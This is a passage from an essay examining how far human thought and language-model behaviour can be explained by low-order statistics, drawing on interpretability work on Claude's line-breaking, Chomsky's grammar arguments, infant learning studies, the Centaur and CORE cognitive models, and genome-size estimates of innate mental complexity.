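This is one experienced teacher's impression, and "low-order" must be read generously to be true even of weak essays. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) generated a sample of text using only the statistics of word pairs. It contains the passable stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this", but it has no topic and makes no point. He noticed that such samples hold together for about twice the span the statistics cover, whereas a bad student essay stays on topic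 for pages. Hanson allowed for this by applying his orders at larger scales too, so that a writer might know what kind of sentence usually follows a given kind of first sentence. That makes his claim more plausible, but it also means that babbling requires categories of sentence, which nobody can get from a table of word counts.

In 2019 the blogger Sarah Constantin extended the idea to readers. OpenAI had just released sample texts written by GPT-2. One, in the style of a science news story, described newly discovered unicorns as having a distinctive horn and then called them four-horned. In another, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. The samples looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she concentrated. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing odd even when they tried. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright,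 but most of them could not solve a simple math problem.

OpenAI had picked out good samples, and she relied on a handful of acquaintances rather than an experiment. Her observation is still easy to repeat with any dull document, and it suggests that inattentive readers check little beyond whether neighbouring phrases fit together. It is poor evidence that low-order correlations are enough to *write* such prose, because GPT-2 can draw on about a thousand preceding tokens at once, rather than a table of short sequences.

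### What training rewards and what the network does

A language model's training objective, the score it is trained to improve, is plainly statistical in next-token prediction. The learned mechanism, meaning what the trained network does internally to solve a task, may not be statistical.

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argued that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors confuse what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but nobody solves an equation by thinking about reproduction. Alexander holds that the most powerful way people learn from experience, also a product of evolution, is by predicting the next sensory input. In an example he admits is oversimplified, a child learns addition partly because only addition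 predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child who then carries the one in a longer sum is doing arithmetic, and isn't predicting anything.

Alexander's example of a learned mechanism comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width. A person typing such text can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a series of numbers standing for tokens. It still put the breaks in the right places by the third line of a passage, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

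In one test passage the width was 50 characters and the current line already had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which with its space and full stop needs ten, so it had to go on a new line. The researchers found that the model gets there in stages:

1. It estimates how many characters the current line contains. The network represents each count from 1 to 150 as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions, so that six numbers fix its position. A straight line would crowd neighbouring counts together, and a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful.
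2. It compares the count with the width of earlier lines. Attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate one curve against the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they show how much room is left.
3. It compares the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to produce.

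The researchers then replaced the activity that stood for 42 characters with the average activity for some other count, and the model's prediction about the line break changed. When they deleted the six dimensions, its predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly anywhere else. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve.

So next-token prediction can produce a mechanism that counts, compares and decides. Alexander is right that this looks nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which. But it isn't quite arithmetic either, because it relies on an average, which is clearly statistical. The network first estimates the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last break by the average length of a token, about four characters, and then corrects for unusually long or short ones.

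The mechanism also seems suited to the line lengths the model usually processes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an ideal spiral to a model's internal representation of the character count. The spiral accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range was extended to 300. The curve may just take a different shape for long lines, but someone who understood counting would not need a different method beyond 150 characters.

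Networks can also change their mechanism while the objective stays the same. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small network as it learned to break lines. The counting curve appeared at about the same time as accurate predictions, and deleting it before then did no harm. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. The models became better at predicting this text early in training, then became worse as they began to rely on structure it lacked.

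Not all the evidence shows models learning low-order patterns before high-order ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on an invented language and found that the models started with its broadest word categories, not with local pairs. Early on, they systematically predicted sequences they had never seen. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may simply favour the most common patterns in their data, which are often low-order.

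### Whether the brain is a prediction machine

Alexander's comparison relies on predictive processing (also called predictive coding), the theory that the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict incoming signals, and learns from its mistakes. In the usual version, higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. A wrong note in a familiar tune therefore causes much more signaling back to the higher areas than an expected note does.

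Some well-known findings fit. When people hear a run of identical tones and then a different one, electrodes on the scalp pick up an extra response within about a quarter of a second, even if they are focusing on something else. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a layered network to predict patches of natural images and pass on its errors. Some of its units came to respond strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as many cells in the visual cortex do.

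Critics suggest that a new tone may get a bigger response because the cells that respond to the repeated tone have tired, while those that respond to the new one are fresh. But tiredness does not easily explain why the brain also responds when an expected tone fails to arrive. Another objection is that if the brain worked only to avoid surprises, people should seek out dark, silent rooms. Defenders reply that people have built-in expectations of eating and moving about, which would soon go unmet in such a room. That may be so, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can add an expectation to explain every behaviour.

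Alexander calls predictive coding the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms. These findings do not establish that, but his main argument does not require so strong a claim. Even if prediction does train the brain, the theory describes a learning rule, which supports the idea that the rule is short. It does not specify what kind of operation a trained brain carries out when it plans a holiday, just as next-token prediction did not specify how Claude would count characters.

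### Chomsky's case against word statistics

The linguist Noam Chomsky had attacked the scale of orders long before Hanson used it. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, gave two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily. Chomsky assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English, and argued that a statistical model would therefore have to reject both on the same grounds. Similarly, a speaker who has never encountered "a fragile whale" or "a fragile of" knows at once which is possible.

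His deeper argument, in a footnote, counts against a window of any fixed size. "The man who sold the old boats are here" is ungrammatical because "man" does not agree with "are". But its opening words could begin a grammatical sentence and its closing words could end one ("the men who sold the old boats are here"), so a window must include both "man" and "are" to reveal the error. A speaker can put any number of words between the two, so for any window size, some ungrammatical sentence will look fine in every window.

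Fernando Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, answered the argument from the two strings. It assumes that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Statisticians had a way to avoid this before Chomsky wrote, based on work by Turing and I. J. Good, which sets aside some probability for unseen events. Pereira then used a model that sorts words into 16 hidden classes, which it finds for itself:

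chance that y follows x = sum over the classes of (chance that x leads to the class × chance that the class produces y)

Such a model can learn that "colorless" is likely to be followed by the kind of word that "green" is, even if the two never appear together in its training text. One trained on newspaper text gave Chomsky's grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. Jon Sprouse and colleagues still doubt that the probability of word strings can serve as a theory of grammar, but they concede that the argument fails for these two strings.

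People generalise in a similar way. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) taught volunteers an artificial grammar. The volunteers then recognised grammatical sequences whose word pairs had never appeared in the training examples. Learning classes of words might explain this result, which counting pairs cannot.

Pereira's small model doesn't answer the footnote's objection, because it looks back only one word and so can't use "man" when it reaches "are". Language models do handle agreement over long distances, since they can use everything earlier in the passage. Chomsky was therefore right about counts and fixed windows, but his argument does not rule out learning grammar from examples. He said that a richer relation between statistics and syntax was not unthinkable, but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

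He was also right that being grammatical is different from being probable, and better prediction doesn't change that. A grammatical sentence about fragile whales may be far less probable than a common slip of the tongue, so anyone who wants to get grammar from a prediction machine must say where in the machine to find it.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar case about thought in general. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes operate on the parts. A mind that can combine "John", "loves" and "Mary" one way can then combine them the other way.

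They argued that in a network of associations, one of these thoughts could exist without the other. They accepted that someone could arrange a network so that the two always came together, but objected that nothing about networks as such requires this, whereas in people it seems to hold without exception. And if a network did this by implementing symbols and rules, it would only be the hardware for a mind of the older, rule-following kind.

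A defender of networks can answer that the pressure to be systematic may come from the task. A network with limited capacity that must handle endless new combinations does better if it represents the parts separately than if it stores each combination whole. Futrell and Hahn showed a similar result for languages in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025). They measured how much information about a sequence's past any predictor must use to predict its future, and asked which languages keep this amount low.

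In one simulation, every message reported the results of three weighted coin tosses in three letters. The code could be systematic, with each letter reporting one coin, or holistic, with no regular relation between letters and coins, so that a reader has to learn each three-letter string as a unit. Of all the unambiguous codes, only the systematic ones made the least demand on a predictor, because each letter was then independent of the others. When two of the coins tended to land the same way, it became better to report that pair with a single unanalysed "word". English does much the same with "cat", a single word that covers fur, whiskers and claws. Real languages fit the pattern too. In all 61 languages the researchers checked, the sounds within words were easier to predict than in scrambled versions of the same words.

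A purely statistical pressure can therefore favour a language with parts and rules for combining them. This weakens the claim that only a mind with built-in symbols could explain such structure. But it does not show that a network trained on such a language will always apply the rules correctly to new combinations, so researchers have had to test that by experiment.

### A definition that could turn out false

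Each of these replies defends statistics by broadening what counts as statistical, from counts to hidden classes to whatever a network can learn. The essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* goes furthest, defining a statistical model as a mathematical model that is modified or trained by data points. This definition is reasonable for engineers, but applied to the mind it means only that people learn from experience, which Chomsky and Fodor never denied.

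Hanson's scale has the same weakness at its upper end. A table with enough rows can match any skill over a limited range of cases. For example, 810,000 rows would cover every sum of two three-digit numbers, and each row would be a correlation between the digits of the question and the digits of the answer. For ten-digit numbers the table would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ rows, while the carrying rule taught in school stays the same length. If the rule counts as statistical because a table can give the same answers, then every other computation counts as statistical too.

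The claim has content only if it limits the order of the statistics involved. Belrose and colleagues devised a test that sets such a limit. They adjusted the pixels of a photograph of a Pekinese dog so that the range of values at each point matched that of goldfish photographs. The picture still shows a dog, with slightly redder fur. Early in training, image-recognition networks tended to classify pictures edited this way by their borrowed statistics, as if the dog were a goldfish. With more training, they came to use higher-order structure.

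Adapted to people as well as machines, the test gives a definition. Someone or something performs a task by a *statistical operation of order k* if both of these hold:

- Changing how often combinations of up to k items occur changes the answers to match, even where that makes them wrong.
- Removing every regularity that links more than k items leaves performance about as good as before.

The items may be words, sounds or learned categories, but k and the number of categories have to be small, and whoever makes the claim has to fix both in advance. Otherwise a model could keep a separate category for every possible history, which would amount to the giant table again. With k = 1, a reader could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because both contain the same words.

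This strict sense matters for the claim in step 2 that human thought is largely statistical. That claim is false if people usually get the right answer when low-order regularities point to a wrong one. Anyone who still sees a dog in the reddened photograph does this in one small case. By Hanson's account, the median student failed to do it on his exams, though the few who understood the theory succeeded. Step 3 doesn't require the mind to be statistical in the strict sense, because training can also produce higher-order mechanisms, such as the one Claude uses for line breaks.

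## How far statistics account for what people do

Psychologists have often tested how well low-order regularities predict what people do. They have less often studied cases where such a regularity predicts a wrong answer, though these cases better test whether people think statistically in the strict sense.

### Infants and readers

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996) tested whether a simple statistic could be enough:

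transition probability from X to Y = number of times Y follows X ÷ number of times X occurs

In one experiment, 24 infants heard two minutes of monotone synthetic speech with no pauses, made up of four invented words, including "golatu" and "daropi", in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same syllable. After the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, each with a probability of about a third. The infants then heard some of the words again, along with "part-words" that ran across a boundary, such as "tudaro" from "golatu daropi". On average they listened to the part-words for 7.6 seconds and to the words for 6.8. Infants often listen longer to something unfamiliar, so they had apparently picked out the words.

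The infants had also heard the part-words less often than the words, and might simply have counted whole sequences. In 1998 the same researchers changed how often each word occurred so that the words and part-words in the test had been heard equally often, and infants still told them apart. This is good evidence that infants track a statistic linking two syllables. It doesn't establish that they learn real vocabulary this way, since real words vary in length and infants also have to learn what they mean.

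Infants also learn patterns that transition probabilities can't capture. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Gary Marcus and colleagues played babies two minutes of phrases such as "ga ti ga", in which the last syllable repeats the first. They then tested the babies on syllables they had not heard before, so counts of those syllables could not help. Fifteen of the 16 infants paid more attention to phrases that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, such as "wo fe wo". A statistical learner could detect the pattern if it recorded whether each syllable matched an earlier one, but it would then be using something close to what most people would call a rule.

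Adults take longer to read less probable words. A word's surprisal, defined as −log₂ of its probability, measures how unexpected it is. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy (2013) estimated probabilities from a table of three-word sequences and compared them with the time people spent on each word. Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal, from almost certain words to ones with a probability of about one in a million. So if halving a word's probability added 3 milliseconds, halving it again would add about 3 more.

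This is a correlation, and a reader who has followed the story also finds the next word easier to predict. Predictability doesn't fully account for reading times when readers have to reinterpret a sentence partway through. In "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation", most people assume that the suspect did the sending, and have to start again at "deserved". In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed about 2,000 people on sentences of this sort and found that they slowed down far more than the surprisal of the words predicted. Something besides prediction takes up the extra time, probably rebuilding the sentence.

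### Experts and formulas

Unlike reading, which is fast and mostly automatic, diagnosis and forecasting are supposed to take thought, but simple formulas do them surprisingly well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained judges with a formula on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

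These comparisons show that statistics can replace an expert's judgement, but not that the expert was using statistics. Lewis Goldberg (1970) came closer to the second question in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He had the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had looked at the personality-test scores of 861 patients and rated each as psychotic or neurotic. For every psychologist he fitted a weighted sum of the scores:

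predicted judgement = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + ...

He chose the weights to imitate the psychologist and ignored the true diagnoses. Yet the imitations were on average slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Their correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists.

A formula that copies a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person because it is consistent. Suppose a psychologist follows a policy whose results correlate 0.40 with the truth, but because of tiredness and distraction, the psychologist's actual judgements correlate only 0.80 with that policy. If the lapses are random, the judgements correlate 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 with the truth. A formula that applies the policy without lapses would correlate 0.40 with the truth.

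In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes gave a reason to doubt that the psychologists were adding up weighted scores in their heads. He replaced the fitted weights with random ones, requiring only that each have the right sign. On Goldberg's patients, these random formulas scored 0.30 on average, and a formula with equal weights scored 0.34. If almost any weights do about as well, a good fit reveals little about the weights an expert uses, or whether the expert uses weights at all. Dawes also thought people were needed to choose what to measure and were bad mainly at combining the measurements.

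Meehl described a case in which a person should predict better than a formula. Suppose the formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema on Fridays, and one Friday he breaks his leg. The data on his past Fridays include no broken leg, so the formula still predicts that he will go, but anyone who hears about the injury knows that he will stay at home. Experts can't often exploit such exceptions, because they tend to see them where there are none. That may be why Grove and colleagues found so few studies in which experts predicted better than formulas.

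### Centaur

Each of these studies concerned one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many with a single language model, Centaur. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices, and wrote out every session as text, including the instructions, the choices and any feedback. They then took Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and trained it further to predict each participant's next choice. This fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of their number.

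The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made. Llama without the extra training assigned it 56%, and models that psychologists had designed for the tasks assigned it 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that differed from the training data. One was a variant of the two-step task, which psychologists use to tell habit from planning. A player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other's about three times in ten. On the planet, the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the ship flies to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A player acting out of habit would choose the same ship again, while a planner would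 switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. Real players' choices show a mix of habit and planning.

Centaur was trained on the spaceship version of the task, but it also predicted people's choices better than the specialised model in a version with magic carpets. It did so again on a gambling game with three options, though the closest game in its training had two. On logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, a subject left out of its training, its average error was 1.65, compared with Llama's 1.92. If the questions had the usual five options, both models did worse than assigning equal probability to each option, which would have scored 1.61.

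The first objection was that Centaur might predict people's choices without using the task description. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use this pattern in any game. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when it received no task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed the history of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used four of the tasks Centaur predicted best. It still outperformed the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J", and on two when they deleted everything except the choices.

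Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions, but their evidence is mixed. Centaur did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of that text, and where only the instructions were missing, it could have inferred the game from the record of play. However, the trials with only the choices do show that what people choose in such experiments depends a good deal on what they have just chosen, a low-order regularity of the kind Hanson had in mind.

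A model can also predict people well without behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a player choosing between two slot machines, where the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts the player will repeat the last choice will be right on most turns, but if it played the game itself, it would never change machines. When they had Centaur play, feeding its own choices back to it, it responded only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. In another game, people explore more when they have many turns left, and Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same game, but they had compared total winnings and a measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how play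 changed from turn to turn.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur outside the range of its data. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, his team got the model to recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and to give reaction times of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues added that even a model without such faults might offer no insight, because predicting successfully is not the same as explaining.

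Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) made this last complaint most fully in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to get stronger the longer they are left alone. Centaur could learn to predict such people as readily as real ones, so its success with real ones does not explain why people behave as they do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that ordinary language models came close to Centaur's score on the two-step task when given a description of it but no fine-tuning. The researchers had to estimate the scores differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good score is not a sign of any particular mechanism.

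This criticism of Centaur as psychology seems right, but it does less to weaken step 3 of the accident argument, which says that people could reproduce thought without being able to explain it. The findings of Namazova and colleagues weaken that step more, because they show Centaur failing to reproduce the behaviour.

Binz and colleagues had claimed only that Centaur was a step towards a theory, and they gave an example of how it might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that in those cases people had sided with a reliable expert against the majority. They therefore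 combined the two parts of the rule into a weighted average, which is a weighted sum like Goldberg's. It fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand.

### A much smaller model

Two of Centaur's authors went further in October 2026. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, did not answer the critics point by point, but they called Centaur a black box and built a model out of principles that psychologists already accepted. They named it CORE. It has 452,608 weights, which at 16 bits each would take up less than a megabyte. It reads the transcript of an experiment as a string of speech sounds and does nothing except write to memory and read from it. At each sound, every one of its six layers updates its memory in roughly this way:

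new memory = old memory, partly faded + learning rate × (what came − what memory expected) × cue

Memory therefore changes most when something unexpected happens. How fast it fades and how much it learns depend on the context.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 62 studies. In 47 of the studies, it predicted people's choices in held-out sessions better than Centaur did. The comparison probably favored CORE, which had trained on other sessions of the same studies, while the published version of Centaur had trained on an older and smaller collection. The more important test was to have CORE take part in the experiments itself, much as Namazova and colleagues had done with Centaur. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects reported in the original studies, including all 11 related to exploration. A version with one layer instead of six reproduced only 22.

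This is the best evidence so far that a few simple, statistical operations account for much of what people do in psychology experiments. But such experiments are a narrow sample of human life. CORE predicts only button presses, in sessions that mostly last under an hour, on tasks that were deliberately simplified. It did worst where people bring knowledge with them. It could not spot ungrammatical sentences, because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. In one of the three two-step experiments, it also missed the sign of planning, which Binz and Schulz attribute to its lack of a planning mechanism. They also concede that it is unclear what CORE's weights compute, although its principles are clear.

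### One example and new combinations

CORE learns over many trials, but people sometimes need only one. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten letter from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same letter, in someone else's handwriting, among twenty. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard deep network of the period.

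The researchers also wrote a program that treats a letter as a series of pen strokes. It had learned from other alphabets which strokes are common and how they usually join, and it looked for the most likely way that someone drew the new letter. It was wrong 3.3% of the time. One example cannot supply frequencies for a new letter, so people must be using something they already know, perhaps about how hands make marks. But the program also got its knowledge from examples, and it searches by calculating probabilities. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people recognize letters by matching pixels, but it doesn't show whether people learn from experience how to learn from one example.

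Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) took up the older question of whether networks can combine known parts in new ways, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds must have. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they taught 25 people a tiny invented language through examples. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red ones, then someone who has never seen "wif fep" should infer that it means three green circles. People gave exactly the right answer about 81% of the time. Many of their mistakes had a pattern, such as treating every word as the name of one circle.

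A neural network then took the same test and scored about 82%, making similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni had trained it on a long series of small languages in which the meanings of words kept changing. Memorising what "dax" meant was useless, so the network could succeed only by working out each language from its examples. This result contradicts the claim that a network can't be systematic unless someone builds the rules in. It doesn't show that any training would be enough, because Lake and Baroni designed the series to teach this skill. Even with that training, the network failed when a test required longer answers than it had practised.

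Small children go beyond simple counts when they think about causes. In *Causal Learning Mechanisms in Very Young Children*, Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2001) used a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets", were on top. Some children saw block A set off the box by itself, then block B fail to, and then both together set it off twice. Others saw A work three times by itself, and B fail once and then work twice by itself. In both cases the box played two of the three times B was on it. Children aged three and four usually called B a blicket only in the second case.

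Counting how often B and the music went together can't explain this, because the count was the same. A learner like CORE could still get it right. Once A has set off the box, its memory predicts music whenever A is present, so it learns little about B from the music. The children may have reasoned about causes or learned from surprise, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Remembered orders and worked-out ones

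*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that separates two ways of thinking with a task on which they should produce opposite patterns of error. The paper begins with two easy questions. The first is whether a windmill is larger than a toaster, which almost everyone knows at once, though few have ever compared them. The second is whether Leo is taller than Zoe, if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe. Most people have to work that out.

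They call the quick method geometric. Experience has given each thing a place on a mental scale, and the answer comes from comparing two places. They call the slow method algebraic, because it applies a rule to one statement after another. Suppose that each place on the scale is blurred by a random error with a standard deviation of one position, and that each link in a chain of statements goes right 95% of the time. Both numbers are invented, but they give the shape of the prediction:

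| Places apart in the order | Correct when comparing places | Correct when linking statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

Distance makes the question easier for the quick method and harder for the slow one.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned which of seven pictured objects some aliens preferred, seeing only pairs that were next to each other in the order of preference. When they later compared any two of the seven from memory, they were more accurate the further apart the objects were in that order, but distance made no significant difference to their speed. They also answered questions about new objects with the necessary clues on the screen. On these questions, they were slower and less accurate the further apart the objects were. If they had used the clues to build a scale and compared places on it, the distant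 pairs would have been easier.

The second experiment tested how people reason from statements that may conflict with what they already know. People read eight sentences that put nine animals in order of weight, then said which of two animals was heavier according to the sentences. For 49 people the sentences matched the real weights, and they again did better when the two animals were further apart in the order. For another 50 the order was scrambled, so that a dog might outweigh a horse. This group made more mistakes, especially where the sentences contradicted what they knew, and they were slower and less accurate when the animals were further apart. Their knowledge of real animals led them towards wrong answers, as a statistical account would predict, but they were also doing something else that took longer with each extra link between the animals.

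Russin and colleagues then found the same two patterns in language models. Fifteen of 18 models were better at distant pairs when they compared real things from memory, such as the populations of countries, and worse at them when they had to link new statements. In one model, the researchers erased the part of its internal activity that represented rank. The model got worse at the remembered orders but could still reason its way through new ones. When they instead disabled 32 of the 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the statements while the model reasoned, it got worse at new orders but could still use the remembered ones. Researchers can't do this to people, and the nearest human evidence is older and more limited, such as patients with damage to the front of the brain who could not put names in order from scrambled statements.

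This evidence covers only one kind of inference, and the researchers excluded many participants who did not follow the instructions or answered at chance. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that human thought is not all statistical in the strict sense. People can apply a rule to statements they have never seen, sometimes against what they have learned to expect. The statistical account works much better for quick or practised activities, such as picking out words in a stream of speech, reading easy prose, or repeating a choice that was rewarded last time.

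How quickly people respond is only a rough guide to whether statistics can account for what they do. The infants in Marcus's study picked up a pattern of repetition without any sign of deliberating, while the psychologists in Goldberg's gave considered professional opinions that a weighted sum could imitate. Old associations can also affect careful reasoning. Russin and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted believable but invalid arguments more often when they had to hurry, and others in which people accepted such arguments even while reasoning aloud at their own pace.

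The slower kind of thought doesn't have to come from a separate, built-in system either. Russin and colleagues trained small networks on 100 different orderings of the same items and varied how often each came up. Networks trained almost entirely on the same few orderings memorised them and did poorly on new ones. Networks trained equally on all 100 learned to work through the statements, and networks trained on a distribution between these extremes could do both. The training included worked examples of the reasoning, so the networks did not develop it unaided. People mostly get worked examples too, from parents and teachers, but researchers can't vary a childhood in the same way to find out how much depends on them.

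## What the genome and the brain say about complexity

The instructions for growing a brain that can learn have to fit inside a fertilised egg, and most of them are in its DNA. Biologists know how much DNA the egg contains, so they can put a rough upper limit on how long a description of the inborn part of the mind has to be.

### Six billion bits

DNA is a chain of units called base pairs. They come in four kinds, so two bits can record each one. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

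The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this with the brain's wiring. He assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections. Recording where a connection goes means picking one neuron out of 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. So:

bits needed to list the wiring = 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵

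That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

A very small animal doesn't have this problem. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, made the same comparison for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is almost identical from one worm to the next:

| | Roundworm | Human |
|---|---|---|
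| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Most the genome can hold | about 200 million bits | about 6 billion bits |
| Needed to list the wiring | about 90,000 bits | about 3,700 trillion bits |

The worm's genome could list every connection in its nervous system 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it can only contain rules for growing them, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would lay out a grid of any size. The rest of the detail in an adult brain must come from chance and experience.

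In the earlier language model example, the training program was about 200,000 bits long and the finished model 3.2 trillion. The genome is about 500 times shorter than that model, so an inborn mind is small by comparison. But the genome is also 30,000 times longer than the training program, so it could specify a starting design far more elaborate than the program's 600 lines of code.

The brain's share of the genome must be well below 6 billion bits, since the same DNA also specifies the rest of the body. Genome size is also a poor guide to mental complexity. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a human's.

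### The difference from a chimpanzee

Nielsen tried to get a smaller number in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* by counting only the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees. He took the two genomes to differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so he assumed half for the sake of argument and got 125 million bits. At one bit per letter, that is as much information as 25 million English words, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible. He thought a group of specialists might together understand that much.

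Nielsen's figure for the difference is out of date. Older comparisons left out long repetitive stretches of DNA that sequencing machines couldn't piece together. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all of these stretches for six species of ape, including the chimpanzee. Across all the apes they compared, between 12.5% and 27.3% of one species' DNA either had no match in another or did not match one to one. The geneticist Tomas Marques-Bonet told Live Science, in *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, that about 15% to 20% of human DNA has no clear counterpart in chimpanzees.

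Nielsen's method is easy to repeat with these numbers. He counted two bits per base pair and then halved the total, so the answer in bits always equals the number of base pairs:

| What counts as the difference | Share of the genome | Nielsen-style estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's original figure | 4% | 125 million bits |
| Lowest figure for any pair of apes | 12.5% | 375 million bits |
| Marques-Bonet's range | 15–20% | 450–600 million bits |
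| Highest figure for any pair of apes | 27.3% | 820 million bits |

So the estimate perhaps quadruples. But much of the added DNA is repetitive, and repetition takes few bits to describe. Yoo and colleagues found 3.8 million base pairs of gorilla DNA that consist of one stretch of about 36 base pairs repeated around 100,000 times. At two bits per base pair, this comes to 7.6 million bits. If the copies were identical, about a hundred bits would be enough to specify the stretch and the number of repeats.

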